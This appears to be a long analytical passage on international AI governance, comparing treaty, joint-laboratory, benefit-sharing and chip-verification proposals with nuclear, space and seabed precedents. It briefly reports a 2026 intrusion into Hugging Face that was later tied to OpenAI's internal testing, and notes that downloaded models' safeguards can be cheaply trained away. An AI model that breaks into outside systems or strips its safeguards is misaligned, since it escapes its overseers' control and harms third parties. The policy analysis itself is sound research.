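Inspection can make a promise more believable, and it is the main feature that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" copy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty covering any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risk was unacceptable. The treaty uses computation as its threshold because computation requires physical chips from a few suppliers, which makes it easier to detect and count than software. Judging the finished model is harder, and Britain's AI institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

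Other schemes that Scholefield and colleagues review are closer to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a Multinational AGI Consortium, which alone could train models using more than 10²⁴ operations. Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would take over training from 10²³ operations, and nobody could use more than 2.5 × 10²⁵. Nations and companies would keep the less dangerous work, as they would have under the 1946 plans.

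The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests two difficulties for such laboratories. One is the order of the steps, which Washington and Moscow could not agree on. By 2025 companies had already trained models above all of these limits, so the country with the best models would have to decide when to give them up. It could hand them over early and lose its lead before knowing whether the inspections work, or wait and leave its rivals with only a promise that it will hand them over later.

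A government may also refuse any version of the plan, as Stalin probably would have. A joint laboratory has a better chance before governments decide they must have their own superintelligence.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) proposes that the two main rivals back the same laboratory. If both governments had a stake in the winner, neither would gain much by beating the other. The two countries would share control as well as profit, but all other countries would still depend on a promise that they would benefit too.

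### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes an agreement between countries that borrows from Eisenhower's speech, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. Members would regulate their most capable AI systems to prevent catastrophes. Those that stood to gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. All members would try to keep high-risk systems, and the means of building them, away from countries outside the agreement.

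O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, sees the benefits partly as compensation for accepting the rules. The agreement would depend on the supply of chips, and a member that broke the rules could lose access to hardware and software. In 2024 the United States and its democratic allies accounted for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company made the machines needed to produce them.

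A central organisation would publish safety standards, and each government would write them into its own law. Its experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and the most powerful members would also use their intelligence services. O'Keefe doubts governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. The plan also assumes private companies do most of the AI work, because governments may be unwilling to police their own projects.

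Poorer members could choose among several benefits:

- cheaper use of advanced models
- help in adapting models to local needs
- computing capacity reserved for them
- training and other help in building their own expertise
- cash

Most of these are services, and some are money or capability. The chip suppliers would keep most of the control, although O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain the more powerful members.

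O'Keefe warns that a country might take chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and then leave the agreement. India kept the CIRUS reactor in much the same way. An online service avoids this problem because the supplier can switch it off, but that may also make a recipient reluctant to depend on it.

China offers a rival version of the promise. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a mainly Chinese group of experts, calls for AI to serve "the common well-being" of humanity under a system centred on the United Nations, which would give more governments a say over the rules. It also describes China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. The report criticises export controls, which Chips for Peace would use to enforce its bargain, as zero-sum thinking. If China can supply advanced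 chips itself, countries that dislike O'Keefe's terms will be able to get chips from China instead.

### A share in the company

Chips for Peace would leave the leading companies in private hands. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, considers a jointly owned project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The report prefers Intelsat as a model because people would use AGI mainly for business. Earlier writers had often compared such a project to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Hadshar and MacAskill call Intelsat "proof of concept" that countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. They also argue that the United States and its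 allies gained more from Intelsat than they would have if the United States had acted alone.

In January 2026, MacAskill proposed a design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. The project should have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found it, and votes would be allocated by investment, with 52 percent going to the United States. Nobody could train the most advanced models outside the project.

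Intelsat also began with a guaranteed American majority, but Comsat, its American member, could not pass major decisions alone. How much control the new project would share therefore depends on how many votes a major decision needs.

Shareholders would have a better guarantee than a promise, since they would already own part of the project. But a powerful country left outside would face a monopoly controlled by an American majority, which could make it value control more and give it a stronger reason to race. The project would have to offer such a country something else. Poor countries with little to invest would also get few votes, and to benefit much they would need a rule like Intelsat's single rate for all users. A reader who commented on the Intelsat report also argued that a project with many members could hardly stop the technology from spreading.

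### What there is to share

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sort the options for sharing AI's benefits by what the recipient gets. A government or company can share the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people. It can also provide access to finished systems or give money from profits or taxes. These options correspond to capability, services and money, and none gives the recipient a vote.

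The best choice depends on the purpose. Cheap access to a foreign model may help a poor country's economy grow, but it does little to help a government that wants to develop and regulate its own AI. Powerful countries also have their own motives, including larger markets for their companies and diplomatic support against rivals.

Dennis and colleagues discuss five ways that benefit sharing could go wrong. It may be unnecessary, because markets spread software quickly. By January 2025 people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, though the companies excluded several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Sharing may also spread dangerous capabilities, give way to rivalry between the leading states, or fail because the parties want different things. Finally, a supplier can use sharing to coerce recipients, because a country that has planned around a service may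 be worse off if the supplier withdraws it than if it had never had the service.

Dennis and colleagues agree that a credible promise makes losing a race less bad. But sharing the technology itself could draw more countries into the race. Suppose a lagging country has a 5 percent chance of winning, winning is worth 60 more than losing, and competing costs 5. The expected gain from competing is only 3, so the country stays out. If the leader shares enough technology to raise that chance to 20 percent, the expected gain rises to 12 and the country joins the race. Sharing cash is less likely to have this effect, unless the recipient spends it on chips.

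Dennis and colleagues would start with low-risk help, such as internet infrastructure and applications for development, and leave the larger bargains to a forum that includes poorer countries.

Giving models away would share capability most widely, but an open licence alone is not enough to do this. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that no AI system has yet been formally recognised under the international standard for digital public goods. Many people who are legally free to use an open model lack the computers, data or expertise to run it. Similarly, when the Outer Space Treaty declared space free for all to explore in 1967, most countries lacked the means to explore it.

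| Proposal | Closest earlier model | What it would share |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | None | Control, equally among living people |
| Common good principle | The benefit clauses | Benefits of an unspecified kind |
| Inspection treaty | IAEA safeguards | Some control, through auditors who can stop work |
| Joint laboratory | The 1946 plans | Capability and control, among members |
| Joint US–China laboratory | The 1946 plans | Capability and control, between two countries |
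| Chips for Peace | The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA | Mostly services, with some money and capability |
| Intelsat for AI | Intelsat | Money and control, in proportion to investment |
| GovAI's options | Nuclear aid and seabed royalties | Money, services or capability |
| Open models | Published science | Capability, for those who can run them |

### Whether everyone has a claim

The argument about races gives a leading country a reason to share with anyone who might overtake or sabotage it, such as China, but not with a country like Malawi. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) look to moral philosophy for a reason to share with everyone. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, they argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from technologies that transform the world, which probably include advanced AI. In their view, an opportunity to benefit is not enough if people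 cannot use it.

They begin with two inventions. In the 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, invented forceps for difficult births and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 a Volvo engineer designed the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use it without paying royalties, giving up income it could have earned.

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments:

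1. **Human rights.** People have rights to essentials such as food and health care, and technology is sometimes the only way, or the best one, to provide them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also includes a right to share in the benefits of science. But this claim runs out once people's basic needs are met.
2. **Beneficence.** If someone can do enormous good at little cost, they ought to do it. Critics reply that advanced AI costs a great deal to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small compared with the possible gains, though they accept that some philosophers would count the absolute cost.
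3. **Circumstances of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a rich country. This is unfair, and technology can reduce the difference. Not everyone agrees that unfairness creates a duty for people who did not cause it.
4. **The tree of knowledge.** Inventors use knowledge that others built up over centuries, and they depend on teachers, miners and taxpayers today. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who passively receive a public good need not pay for it. The reply is that AI companies actively collect public knowledge and sell what they make from it.
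5. **Global economic institutions.** Trade and property rules shape people's lives without their consent and often treat poor countries unjustly. Those who profit from these rules, including technology companies, share a duty to put this right.

The fourth argument may not cover everyone, since a fisherman on a remote island may have contributed nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that it may also need the premise that humanity owns natural resources in common. Their practical answer is that nobody can trace all the contributions, so it is best to include everybody.

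Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the arguments leave some questions unsettled. The claim is *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts in favour of sharing but other considerations can outweigh it. It does not fix how much anyone should get, and it allows inventors a larger return. They also do not choose between free access, a global fund and ordinary sales at affordable prices, although they doubt that markets alone will be enough. They do reject a moral right to keep all the benefits.

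They also distinguish the claim to benefit from a right to help govern the technology. They think people probably have that right too, but they do not try to establish it with their five arguments. A company could therefore satisfy the claim by giving everyone on Earth a useful AI service, and still make every decision about the technology.

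## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many do not need the two technologies to be closely alike. This bears on a common objection to proposals such as Chips for Peace, that AI is too different from nuclear technology for the old agreements to be any guide. Some of the works borrow a way of thinking, as in a proposal that adapts nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back from seeking dominance because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Others draw warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan, which looked to Moscow like a way of preserving the American lead. Still others argue that a bold proposal for AI is not absurd, because governments seriously discussed an equally bold one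 in 1946, international ownership of atomic plants.

People who cite the benefit clauses usually want to copy an institution or a rule, so close similarity between AI and the earlier field matters more. Hatz notes that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" also stress the model's limits.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay on the website AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) give three reasons for thinking the analogy does more harm than good. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI also has no ingredient that suppliers can withhold as easily as plutonium or enriched uranium. And a single crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They concede that superintelligence might change the third point by giving its creator a lasting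 advantage, the case that most worries the people who propose sharing.

They would rather copy standards bodies and agreements that manage widely available technology, and they cite the law of the sea convention as an example. The convention is a good example for navigation, where every country with ships gains from common rules, but a poor one for seabed mining, where governments argued for decades over money that nobody has yet earned.

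### A place to stay out of

Governments could keep weapons out of Antarctica without changing anything at home. The treaty's boundary is a line on the map, so anyone can tell whether a station is inside it. AI has no such boundary, because its data centres stand on ordinary industrial land. A government that stayed out of AI would also give up the benefits of using it in its own hospitals, factories and armed forces.

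Governments can still agree to stay out of an activity, and two plans for AI would put a level of capability off limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt the most dangerous advances but leave people free to use existing AI. Plan A, a similar scheme from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, would have the two countries stop in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart in 2040.

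Rivals have also limited how they use a technology that neither would give up. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet warships kept their weapons but avoided dangerous manoeuvres near each other. They also cite a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property.

In November 2026, according to the US government, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. A rule about conduct can copy the Antarctic ban, but it is much harder to check without a visible boundary. Outsiders could see a missile base in Antarctica, but they cannot see whether an officer weighed a decision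 or simply approved a computer's recommendation.

### Rules before profits

In 1960 Eisenhower wanted rules for space before governments had interests there to protect. Nobody had made money from the Moon or the deep seabed when governments wrote the rules for them. The leading AI companies, by contrast, already earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so they would lose income under a rule that made them share it, and they can lobby against such a rule. The seabed negotiations suggest that even the prospect of profit can create opposition. The United States refused to sign the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982 because of its rules on deep seabed mining, although no commercial mining had begun.

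But people who write rules early have to guess. The negotiators of the law of the sea convention designed a ceiling on nickel production for seabed mines that nobody opened, and the Moon Agreement left the terms for mining to be set once mining became feasible. Anyone negotiating over AI today knows what the product sells for. A 1 percent levy on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $1 billion, about eleven times what the seabed authority might collect from one large mine at a 6 percent royalty.

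Intelsat shows that governments can also rewrite the terms of a business that is already running. Its first satellite began carrying paid traffic in 1965, and the members agreed to reduce American control six years later.

There may still be time for an early agreement on the largest gains from AI, because nobody has built a superintelligence or knows who will. Bostrom's common good principle relies on that uncertainty. Another opportunity could come after a shock. Hatz cites research by Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that between 1944 and 1951 statesmen seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive, because the bomb had frightened them. Those ideas still failed, and the bomb already existed for most of that period.

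AI's profits do make restraint easier for outsiders to recognise. When governments promised not to claim the Moon, it was hard to tell whether they were giving anything up, but a country or company that held back a profitable model would lose income it could otherwise expect.

### How long a lead lasts

Eisenhower had something to offer in return for inspections. In 1953 the United States had about ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and for years afterwards it could supply reactors and enriched fuel that most countries could not make. By December 2026 the best AI models whose weights anyone can download were only months behind the best closed ones. A government that can wait a few months for a free model has less reason to accept inspectors in return for a slightly better one.

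In a series on the blog The Next Frontier, Prasad and Hatz name this competition as one of three obstacles to a "grand bargain" for AI like the one in Atoms for Peace, which offered peaceful technology in return for limits on weapons. A leader under pressure from rivals finds it hard to use its lead to reduce risk, or to promise credibly that it will put safety first.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has modelled how quickly such a lead disappears if the leader pauses. The follower starts six months behind and has two ways to improve:

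*follower's monthly gain = its own research + 10.6 percent of the gap*

The second term stands for ideas that spread from the leader. Gan's scale of capability runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If that distance is 100 points, the gap begins at about 5.8. At that gap, the follower gains about 0.62 points a month from the leader's ideas and 0.14 from its own research. When the leader stops, the follower has less to copy each month as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag.

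A joint pause gives both countries some protection, but less as time passes. Both keep adding chips, so a follower that secretly resumed research could move faster than at the start. By the 24th month it could catch up in less than six months. With Gan's figures for costs and payoffs, the agreement holds only while the leader would have nearly seven months to respond, which is true for about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months, still short of the five years Plan A calls for. If it cost twice as much, the two countries could not sustain a pause at all.

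As Gan acknowledges, these numbers describe an invented scenario. But any pause that lets chips accumulate makes later cheating faster. A treaty that also limited new chips would slow this effect.

A long lead still exists in chips. A few companies dominate the supply, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to last for some years. Horowitz and Kahn are less confident. They point to large-scale chip smuggling into China and expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. Prasad and Hatz add the political objection that withholding chips could deepen the division between rival blocs and provoke the race that the bargain was supposed to prevent.

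In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Washington kept export controls on chips out of the talks.

A short lead need not ruin an agreement, though. Since 1960, many countries have had the skills to build a nuclear bomb and have not built one. That year, the British politician Denis Healey wrote that "so far no country has resisted the temptation" to build a bomb once it was able to. An essay in Asterisk magazine quotes him as an example of the early pessimists, who assumed that the barriers to nuclear weapons were technical and overlooked the political ones. But countries had years to decide whether to build a bomb, during which their allies could dissuade them, whereas a country can download an AI model in an afternoon.

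### The line between safe and dangerous use

Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and bomb designers prefer about 90 percent. Klyman and Piliero argue that this gives nuclear inspectors a hard line between peaceful and military use, and that AI has no such line. A system that helps a chemist find a new drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The lack of a clear line is the third obstacle that Prasad and Hatz describe. If AI has no "weapons-grade" version, it is hard to write a bargain that shares safe AI and bans the dangerous kind.

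The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the nuclear line was never so clear. She writes that most disputes over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where the line was, and that governments settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful. Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no maximum. The physical line is also less clear than it looks, because a plant that has enriched uranium to 20 percent has already done about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 percent.

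The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI law applies extra rules above 10²⁵ operations, and Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a 10,000-fold range. Even if governments agreed on a threshold, it would not last. PRCP (2024), a Prague research centre, notes that nuclear inspectors work with fixed quantities, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, whereas the computation needed for a given AI ability falls as programmers find better methods. If it halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 10²² within ten years. Some researchers favour revising the threshold every couple of months.

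Prasad and Hatz suggest watching what models can do instead. Under an "if-then commitment", a developer may continue until tests reveal a dangerous ability agreed on in advance, and must then take agreed precautions. This avoids the falling threshold, but the tests are hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer questions about biology and still not help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests more convincing evidence, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make one with the model's help.

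Röhrlich's history makes it plausible that governments could agree on an imperfect threshold for AI. But they would have to renegotiate it far more often than the nuclear one, and each rival would know which figure would suit its own next model.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can walk round an Antarctic station or weigh plutonium. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) stresses that nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat, and that no comparable method can detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Most plans for verification start with chips because they are the most physical part of AI.

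According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must check both that a country's declared data centres are doing only what their owners say and that the country has no undeclared ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well anyone could locate the world's advanced AI chips, which they estimate at 20.2 million. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of data centres includes only large, visible sites, so the buildings it covers hold just 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips could remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

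Whether a satellite can spot a hidden site depends mainly on the site's cooling equipment. The sizes below are measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Size of site | Power | What shows from outside | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water chillers on a fairly small building | Good |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much lower |
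| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

The table assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Running at about 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s could reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a month, while 1,000 would need almost ten months. Scher and Thiergart (2025) add in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers may learn to train one large model across many small sites, which would make the size of any single building less informative.

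At a declared site, inspectors can confirm the number and type of chips by visiting. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Switching them off would settle the matter, at great cost to everybody who uses them. Baker and colleagues list six better methods:

- security features inside the chips, which would record what they did
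- devices that read the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure power use and compare it with the declared work
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

Governments could use the last three now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. The first three would give better evidence, but a cheat could probably get round them until engineers have done much more work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could test each other's claims without seeing each other's secrets. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verifying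 detailed rules for AI in weapons.

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose inspections that do not depend on new devices. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to the buildings and permission to read internal messages, code and records of computer use. Many companies already keep such records by recording their employees' screens. Critics object that this would hand over trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja answer that determined governments can steal those secrets anyway, and that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads inside each other's bases for more than twenty years.

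Inspectors with that much access would probably notice a large forbidden project at the company they were watching, but not necessarily one elsewhere. Iraq, for example, kept accurate accounts of its declared nuclear material while it enriched uranium in secret. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for hidden projects by comparing chip makers' sales records with the declared sites, but the million chips that may be missing suggest how much such a comparison could overlook.

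At present most checks on AI companies are weaker than this. Laws in several countries rely partly on self-reporting by developers, which scientific advisers to the United Nations (2025) say cannot replace outside verification. Baker argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) that with enough preparation, checking AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear arms. Chinese and Western researchers are now working on this together, but *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that still vary in maturity and need further testing.

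### Companies, and the states that answer for them

Governments built the first bombs and the first rockets, but companies build most advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero cite a count of notable models from 2023, which credits 51 to companies and two to governments. Companies also cannot easily restrain themselves. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow development. Fortune (2026) explained that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, so the companies wanted neutral, government-backed checks that would apply to all of them at once.

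Space law already has a rule for private companies. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities need the "authorization and continuing supervision" of a state. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which in 1962 had wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which was creating Comsat that year and would not agree.

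A related rule in Article VII makes the launching state liable for damage. A 1972 convention added that the state must pay for harm on the ground even if nobody was careless. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris across northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million.

Klyman and Piliero think a similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their companies. An incident from 2026 shows how it might work. According to Fortune, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected and contained an intrusion into its systems, and OpenAI did not connect the activity to its own internal testing until days later. Both companies are American, but if Hugging Face had been foreign, its government could have held the United States responsible under such a rule without proving that any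 official knew about the test.

The rule would be harder to apply to models that anyone can download. A rocket launch is visible and happens in one place, but a company from one country might train a model in a second, and someone in a third might alter it and use it to attack a fourth. Governments would have to decide which of the first three countries is responsible. They would also need rules for companies to follow, because Article VI requires states to ensure that private activities comply with the rest of the treaty, and AI has no such treaty.

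In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber advised that a state sponsoring a mining company is liable only if it failed to pass suitable laws or to supervise the company properly. The standard is broadly the same for rich and poor states, so that companies cannot look for the most lenient sponsor. An AI company could similarly be tempted to put its data centre in the country with the most lenient rules.

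Article VI still carries over to AI better than most of the rules for space, because it requires only a government with authority over the company, not a boundary or a long technological lead. Its weakness is enforcement, since making a powerful state pay is no easier over AI than over a satellite.

### Selling answers and keeping the model

Canada and the United States had little control over CIRUS once India made its own fuel. An AI company can keep more control because the model's weights stay in its data centre while customers send questions and get answers over the internet. The company can refuse a request, correct a fault for all its customers at once or close an account.

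A developer that releases a model's weights loses the control it has when it offers the model only as a service. Klyman and Piliero note that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further, and nobody can recall the copies. For a country that wants better schools or clinics, access to the service may be worth almost as much as the model itself, and it poses less risk to everyone else. Nothing on the Moon or the seabed is as easy to share in small amounts.

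But people can misuse a service too. A supplier can block an obvious request for a poison, but it is much harder to tell a business writing thousands of sales emails from a propagandist writing thousands of false ones, since each request may look harmless. To catch the propagandist, the supplier has to study what its customers are doing, and a foreign health ministry may not want an American or Chinese company to see its questions. A customer can also collect a model's answers and use them to train its own model.

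A promise of "access to AI" could mean answers from a model, the right to adapt it or the means to build another, and a supplier may be willing to give only the answers. Rented computing power can provide the means to build another, because a customer can use it to train a new model without owning any chips. In November 2026 the United States issued rules that require foreign data centres to get an American licence before they provide computing power to Chinese AI companies, according to Jagran (2026), a Hindi-language Indian newspaper.

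### Countries, people and mankind

The older texts promise benefits to "all countries" or "all mankind", but none includes a way to find out what mankind wants. In practice, governments speak for mankind, under rules that give some much more influence than others.

| Rule | Who decides | How influence is divided |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed authority's Assembly | All member states | One vote each |
| Antarctic Treaty meetings | The 29 states with a vote | Any one can block a decision |
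| IAEA board | 35 states | 13 seats for advanced nuclear technology, 22 by election |
| Intelsat from 1973 | Members | By share of traffic, up to 40 percent |
| Extrapolated volition | Every living person | Equally |

Wasil and colleagues see the IAEA's mixture as a way to combine the influence of advanced countries with a voice for every region. None of the first four rules treats people equally. Nauru, with about 12,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in the seabed authority's Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion, so each Nauruan has more than 100,000 times the voting weight of each Indian. If every person in the world had a vote instead, India and China together would have over a third of the votes, and smaller countries might object to that even more.

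Counting individuals raises a further problem. Suppose three equally large groups have to decide how to spend the revenue from AI, and rank the choices as follows:

- the first group prefers clinics, then schools, then cash
- the second prefers schools, then cash, then clinics
- the third prefers cash, then clinics, then schools

Two-thirds of people prefer clinics to schools, two-thirds prefer schools to cash, and two-thirds prefer cash to clinics. Whatever the project chooses, a majority would rather have something else. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options, majority voting or otherwise, can satisfy a short list of conditions that most people would consider reasonable.

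Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition avoids some of this by having an AI act only where people's considered wishes agree. It is unlikely to settle how to divide money, because a larger share for one person usually means a smaller share for another.

AI developers have already tried, on a small scale, letting the public help write a chatbot's rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on one another's suggestions. They kept the rules that had broad support across groups with different opinions and trained a model to follow them. Although only Americans took part, nothing in the method limits it to one country.

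The participants were deciding how a chatbot should behave, and the company could carry out their wishes by itself at little cost. If a worldwide vote decided to share the revenue from AI, the companies and governments that hold the money would still have to agree to hand it over. Unlike a public vote, a vote by states is a poor guide to what people want, but the governments that take part can tax companies and send the money abroad.
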